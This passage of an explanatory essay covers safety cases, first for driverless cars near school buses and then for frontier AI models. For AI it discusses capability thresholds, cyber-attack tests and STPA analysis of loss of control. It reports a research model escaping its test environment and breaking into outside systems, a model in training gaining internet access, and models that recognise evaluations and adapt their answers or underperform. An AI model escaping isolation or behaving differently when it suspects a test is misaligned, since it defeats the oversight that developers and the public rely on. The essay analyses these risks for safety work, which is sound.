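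The incidents after the update do not show that the cars became worse. The fleet drove much farther in 2026, so total incidents could rise even if each encounter with a bus became safer. To tell whether the cars became better or worse, NHTSA would need the number of stopped buses they met before and after the update. Miles are a poor substitute because a car may drive all weekend without meeting a stopped bus.

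The illegal passes are consistent with the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, because a pass counts in that comparison only if the car hits someone. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 25 violations from Austin and Atlanta would cause 0.025 injuries on average, and the crash statistics would almost certainly show none. Yet most parents would find a 1 in 1,000 risk per pass intolerable, and the total risk would grow with the fleet.

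The defect also seems different from the one in Tempe. A car that slows or stops for the bus has probably detected something relevant, so the error may lie in the decision to move off again. A test of how often the detector recognises school buses could miss this error even if the detector scored very well. An analyst using HAZOP's guide words or STPA's check for commands that end too soon would be led directly to the case of a car that stops and then leaves too early.

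*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that being safer than a human driver on average does not make a vehicle acceptably safe. One problem is that a new technology can shift risk from one group to another. A fleet that prevented many collisions between adults at intersections but endangered children at bus stops could still be safer on average. Regulators already treat some such hazards separately. In January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

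A safety case can treat illegal passing of stopped school buses as a separate claim with its own limit. Under the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses, and the software's behavior around buses would have to stay the same throughout. Simulation and staged tests could supply many of these encounters if they reproduce the circumstances in which the cars moved off too soon. To do that, Waymo has to know why the incidents after the update happened.

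## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A driverless taxi does one job on streets its operator has chosen, but people use the same large language model, such as one behind ChatGPT, to draft letters, repair software and ask about their symptoms. As an agent, the model can also work on a computer for hours without anyone approving each step. Its developers can't write down an operational design domain that covers all these uses, and they don't know its operational profile before release. Without a fixed task, "miss" and "false alarm" also lack the clear meaning they had in the earlier cases. A missed fracture is an error in any hospital, but an accurate explanation of a software flaw helps one user repair it and another exploit it.

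The operational profile also changes in response to the system. People who want to misuse a model search for requests that its safeguards wrongly allow, whereas pedestrians do not look for clothing that a detector fails to recognise. Suppose the safeguards let through one harmful request in 10,000 when testers choose the wording at random. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse whatever worked. The average failure rate on a test set therefore greatly understates the risk from that person.

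Developers of general-purpose AI models need a safety argument for training and testing, well before they have a product, because testing itself can do harm. Testing a fracture detector on archived X-rays endangers nobody, but in July 2026 a research model at OpenAI got out of its isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, describes the incident and the rules that followed.

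### From benchmark scores to safety cases

Developers used to describe a new model mainly by its benchmark scores, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly. These scores rank models but do not show what harm someone could do with one. In December 2023 OpenAI adopted a framework that, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, limited the development and release of models based on their level of risk.

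The later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes similar commitments by other developers. These include halting development if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready, and testing models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

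A threshold specifies when a developer should add safeguards, but not how good they have to be. "Sufficiently minimised" is not a numerical limit, unlike the one in the underwater robot's fault tree. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends safety cases for deciding whether safeguards are good enough. AISI limits each case to a particular training or deployment context, which partly serves as an operational design domain.

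In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

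OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current practice. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections | Evidence for entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation, with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | Structured safety documentation, according to the September guidelines |
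| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, blocking of dangerous requests, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model's behaviour |
| External deployment | Use by customers | Alignment, blocking, later investigation of misuse | Broader safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI says a model's alignment with its developers' intentions is not yet enough to prevent harm, so the company isolates the model during research. Once staff use the model for real work, isolation gives much less protection, and the safety case has to rest more on the model's behaviour. According to 日本時事新聞, the company may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short.

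OpenAI's reviewers are mostly insiders. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards and may check the decision at each stage. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote. In aviation, by contrast, a public authority decides whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough.

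### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for a powerful model is that it can't do the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument for cyberattacks. It breaks a claim about risk into narrower claims until each one could be supported by a test. The table uses the paper's steps, but its entries are a simplified illustration.

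| Step | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. |
| Risk model | A small group with little expertise uses the model to break into a company's network. |
| Proxy task | The model has to compromise a simulated company network. |
| Test setting | It gets suitable tools, enough time and repeated attempts. |
| Evidence | It fails. |

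The argument works only if the proxy task is no harder than the real attack. A model that fails an easier task would presumably fail the real attack too, but failing a harder task doesn't show this. Testers also have to elicit the model's full ability, since it might succeed with better tools or instructions. The argument also depends on identifying all the important risk models, a completeness problem that every hazard analysis has. AISI calls the template a proof of concept and notes that a full case would also cover the developer's safety culture and staff competence.

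The zero-failure rule also applies here, except that a clean trial is now one in which the model fails. Twelve failures in twelve attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 22%. If the true rate were 5%, the model would still fail all twelve attempts 54% of the time, which would give the developer its evidence of inability. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would nevertheless have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer should therefore set a limit on the chance of any success in as many attempts as an attacker could make.

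### When the model passes the test

Inability arguments stop holding as models improve. In April 2026, AISI said that the best models had barely managed beginner-level cyber tasks two years earlier, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That month, an Anthropic model became the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

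AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
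|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A developer could have used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in an inability argument for that model. The same network provides no such evidence for its successors, so the argument no longer has its premise, and a better average score on other cyber tests would not restore it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An attacker could also afford many attempts, since 100 runs at $168 each would cost about $17,000.

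EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) lists several limits of this result. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty, and a configuration error gave the models access to more internal resources than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence, but the rate could differ on other networks. SMIRK's tests were similarly narrow, since their thousands of images showed only three people.

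These limits weaken any estimate of how often the models would succeed against real companies. They do little to support a claim that a model cannot carry out such an attack, because one success disproves that claim and a failure is only weak evidence for it. OpenAI had already stopped making that claim. In September, *Path to Astra* rated Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The safety case for such a model has to show that its safeguards work, and AISI's test provides no evidence about them.

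### Putting probabilities on misuse

Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use, could connect the safeguards to a level of harm. An analyst divides a harmful event into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the probabilities, as in a fault tree. The organisation SaferAI has applied this approach to cyber misuse, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026). Security researchers have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records for estimating some of the probabilities.

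An example with invented numbers shows how a model's capability affects how reliable its safeguards need to be. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for an attack, the safeguards fail to stop 1% of them, and 5% of the attempts that get through lead to a successful attack. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year. If a new model raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, the expected number rises to five. To bring it back to 0.5, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' miss rate from 1% to 0.1%.

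The multiplication assumes that people who get past the safeguards are no more likely than the rest to carry out the attack. This is probably false, because they are likely to be more skilled. If they succeed 20% of the time, the first figure becomes two attacks a year. A cheaper model might also attract more attempts. Still, unlike a capability threshold, the calculation gives a developer a miss rate that it can test and that outsiders can dispute.

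*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* finds that every stage of the calculation fails for a loss of human control over an AI system. Researchers have no agreed way to divide the event into measurable steps, no catastrophe of this kind has occurred, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the probabilities. Smaller incidents, such as the one in July, may eventually help, just as injury crashes help to assess driverless cars when deaths are too rare to be informative. However, developers can count only the incidents their monitoring detects, and these are easier to miss than car crashes.

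### STPA and loss of control

Since the probabilities were unavailable, the June paper used STPA, the hazard analysis of commands and feedback. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes inside a company in time to prevent serious harm. The scenario involves a coding agent at an imaginary AI developer and is based on documents that real developers have published. In the control diagram, three controllers (the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent) ultimately control the company's code.

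The analysis lists six losses and eight hazards. The table follows one hazard through the procedure.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control over the company's infrastructure or code. |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. |
| First constraint | Safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. |
| Second constraint | If they fall behind, the company must notice, then strengthen them or restrict the model. |
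| Unsafe control action | Safety staff shut the agent down too late. |
| Loss scenarios | The decision procedure takes too long, or the warning reaches the staff late. |

An incident three months later shows why delay should have its own entry. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The company's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. Most of the delay came after the person had started checking, so a detection rate of 100% would not have shortened it. The published timings don't show how much of it was necessary investigation. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this shortens only the time after the decision to stop.

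The paper combined STPA with two related methods, one of which examines published plans for missing responsibilities. Using that method, it found four tasks that no named person or team was assigned, including reporting incidents and deciding to pause or restrict a model. It also found a named authority for widening a model's use but none for narrowing it. OpenAI's November document partly fills these gaps by making the Safety Advisory Group responsible for settling disagreements over whether to disclose an incident.

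The other method looks for ways that normal work can weaken a sound design. For example, a company may upgrade its model overnight while its safeguards remain set for the old one. Exceptions to the rules can also accumulate over months, even if each was reasonable when granted. A one-off review before release would miss both problems, so the paper recommends that regulators regularly collect figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention.

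These findings cover only published documents, and real companies may have controls they haven't described. The paper does not rank its hazards because public information provides no basis for estimating their likelihood or severity. It also acknowledges that other analysts would probably produce a different list, and that language models suggested many of the candidate scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured analysis may miss.

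### Models that recognise tests

Every statistical argument so far has assumed that a system given the same kind of input behaves the same way in a test as in use. This assumption is reasonable for a fracture detector, which does not distinguish a researcher's X-ray from a patient's, but it may fail for a language model, which could identify a test from details such as an implausible file or an oddly simple task.

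AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended when it has an opportunity to do otherwise. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

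If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no bad behaviour, the zero-failure rule puts the rate of bad behaviour below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects that it is being tested, and it suspects this in 960 of the tests, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in 40 tests, the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour in that condition is 7.2%. To lower the limit to 0.3%, the developer would need about 25,000 tests, assuming the model suspected the same share of them. If the model suspected every test, no number would be enough, because real use would lie entirely outside the tested scope, in the terms of Kläs and colleagues' formula.

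The 96% figure does not establish that this is happening, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The figure also has to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test in 96% of real conversations too, the clean results would carry over fairly well. The results become less reliable as evidence if the two rates differ and suspicion changes the model's behaviour, so a developer would have to measure both. The inability argument has the same weakness, because a model that recognised a test of a dangerous skill could perform below its ability.

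Developers can make tests more realistic and rely more on monitoring models in use. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Evidence from tests and evidence from use could therefore become less reliable at the same time.

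### How much confidence a case deserves

Confidence in a safety case depends on how likely all its claims are to be true together. If a case needs five claims to be true and an assessor is 90% confident in each, confidence that all five are true is 59% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. The individual figures are also hard to defend. Test results might support 90% confidence that a model fails a proxy task, but there is no comparable evidence that the list of risk models is complete.

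Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found the numbers hard to establish, but the attempt helped improve the argument. This suggests that such figures can help identify the weakest claim, but do not yet justify reporting a single percentage to the people who decide on a release.

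Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases because it is so difficult to secure the systems and to rule out models that deceive their developers. Leveson has objected to safety cases in general, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Her objection applies with some force where the developer writes the case, chooses the tests and makes the final decision.

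Defenders of safety cases can answer that developers make these arguments anyway. A company that releases a model after reviewing its test scores has inferred that the model is safe enough, and a written case lets others examine that inference. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in Zero Energy would look like an improvement on a list of benchmark scores, but in an inability case they contradict a stated premise, so readers can see that the conclusion no longer follows. This helps only if outsiders can read the case. SMIRK's team published its whole safety case, so readers could discover that one requirement had two different limits.
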